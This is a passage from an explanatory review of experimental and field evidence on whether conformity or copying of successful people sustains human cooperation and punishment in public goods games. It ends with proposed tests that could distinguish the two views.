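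Watson and colleagues simulated players who followed the patterns estimated from the experiment to see how contributions would change over a longer period. Average contributions soon settled at about 5.7 points. This level rose or fell with players' general tendency to cooperate, and copying had much less influence on it. Contributions declined toward zero only when the researchers let the tendencies of high earners become more common from round to round.

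### Whether the results count against cultural evolution

The researchers who ran the 2021 experiment believe their results cast doubt on explanations of cooperation based on cultural evolution or a desire to conform. They point out that earlier experiments that seemed to support such explanations often did not show players examples of success. This criticism is fair, because a player who sees only contributions cannot knowingly copy the highest earner. An experiment that leaves out earnings can therefore make common behaviour look more influential than it would if earnings were shown. Outside social dilemmas, McElreath and colleagues similarly found that their estimate of conformity fell sharply once they accounted for the yields people had seen.

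How much this weakens the theory depends on how strongly people must conform for it to work. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a 2020 review, describes a version in which people copy common or prestigious behaviour "naively", with little concern for their own payoffs. The review objects that more sophisticated learners should eventually outcompete people who keep copying behaviour that harms them. It also considers two reasons naive copying might survive. Conformity may have been beneficial in the past and misfire in new situations, or people may use it as a simple rule that works well on average because they cannot examine every case.

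These experiments are hard to reconcile with the simulations by Guzmán and colleagues, in which conformists ignored earnings completely. They are much less of a problem for Henrich and Boyd's model, which already assumes that people copy success. In the earlier example with 20 players, that model needed a conformity weight of only 0.005 to protect punishment.

No experiment described here could detect conformity that weak. If 70% of people follow some behaviour, a weight of 0.005 raises the share of learners who adopt it from 70% to about 70.04%. An experimenter would need to observe several million choices to distinguish this from unbiased copying. The experiments therefore do not rule out the theory, but this is partly because its weakest version is almost impossible to test by watching individuals copy one another. None of the experiments tested whether people copy punishment, either.

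### What people can see outside the laboratory

Success is unusually visible in these games. A player can see that someone contributed nothing and earned 20 tokens more, but few people know how much their neighbours gained by underpaying their taxes. Watson and colleagues note that in other tasks, people use information about how common a choice is mainly when information about payoffs is unreliable. If the same holds for cooperation, people should conform more in ordinary life than in an experiment that displays everybody's earnings.

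People still look for signs of success when earnings are hidden. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (2025) describes how people and other animals find good examples to copy through direct evidence of competence or indirect signs such as age and social rank. These signs reflect how well somebody is doing in general. A free rider may save a little money but lose friends or customers, and a generous person may be visibly prosperous. Copying successful people could then spread cooperation, as it does in the models where people imitate members of better-off groups. In laboratory experiments, people who can identify the most profitable choice tend to copy it, but in a public goods game the experimenter sets the payoffs so that this choice is free riding.

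Recent work on learning outside social dilemmas also suggests that people look for competent examples. According to *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a 2026 review, experimenters usually assign participants someone to observe instead of letting them choose. *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could choose. They preferred partners who performed well and made few random choices, even though a partner who experiments more can reveal options the observer has not tried. Participants with this preference also relied more on imitation. Because such partners are both more successful and more consistent, the experiment does not show which quality attracted participants.

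### Short games and long-lasting norms

Cultural evolution concerns habits and norms that people acquire over years from parents, friends and colleagues, but groups in these experiments lasted between 5 and 20 rounds in Groningen, Britain and China, and six rounds in Watson and colleagues' study. Players were anonymous, so departing from local custom could not damage their reputations. Molleman and Gächter suggest that this may explain their unexpected result, because people in collectivist societies may conform mainly within groups where they have established relationships.

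Players also bring norms from ordinary life into the game. More than a third of the Groningen players cooperated in the first round, and in Watson and colleagues' simulation the players' general tendency to cooperate mattered more than anything they copied. People may have acquired that tendency partly by conforming, but the experiments do not show where it came from. The way players follow one another during the game also does not support a theory that explains only what they bring to it.

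Evidence from outside the laboratory is inconclusive. A 2014 study by Lamba of a social dilemma in 14 Indian villages found no support for either conformity or copying of success. Van den Berg and colleagues object that its analysis treated all villagers as learning in the same way, so the effects of two opposing kinds of learner could have cancelled out. The objection is reasonable given how much individuals differed in Groningen, but it is not evidence that the villages contained conformists.

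In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) spent five years following borrowers in Sierra Leone who took out loans in groups. If a group did not repay in full, all its members lost access to future credit. Cooperation declined over the long term, as it does in the laboratory. Sabin and colleagues traced a key part of this decline to departures from rational behaviour that changed over time, whereas many theories attribute such declines to strategy or to people learning to act more rationally. Group lending differs from a linear public goods game because a borrower can have a selfish reason to help repay the loan. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that cooperation in lasting groups must decline because members discover that they gain more by free riding.

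### What each side would have to find

Supporters of the conformity explanation would have to show that people are disproportionately likely to copy common contributions even when they can see who earns most, and that they still do so once they understand the payoffs. Showing that people contribute more after seeing generous groupmates would not be enough, since reciprocity and unbiased copying would also produce that result. If conformity matters mainly in lasting communities, it should also strengthen as groups stay together longer and members get to know one another.

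Critics would have to show that people prefer to copy successful examples even when success is uncertain and they must infer it from indirect signs. They would also have to show that this preference lowers cooperation outside games designed to make free riding the most profitable choice. Random payoffs, as in Groningen, would help them distinguish copying from resentment.

The two views differ most clearly in what they predict about punishment in a group that already cooperates. In such a group, players who contribute but do not punish earn slightly more than punishers. If conformity maintains the custom of punishing, newcomers should adopt it because it is common, even if they can see this small difference. If people mainly copy success, newcomers should contribute but not punish. Experimenters could test this with a design like that of Baum and Richerson, in which one group of players follows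 another and the cost of punishing varies between series of groups. They could let newcomers choose whether to see how common punishing was or how much punishers earned, and find out how costly punishment must become before newcomers abandon it.
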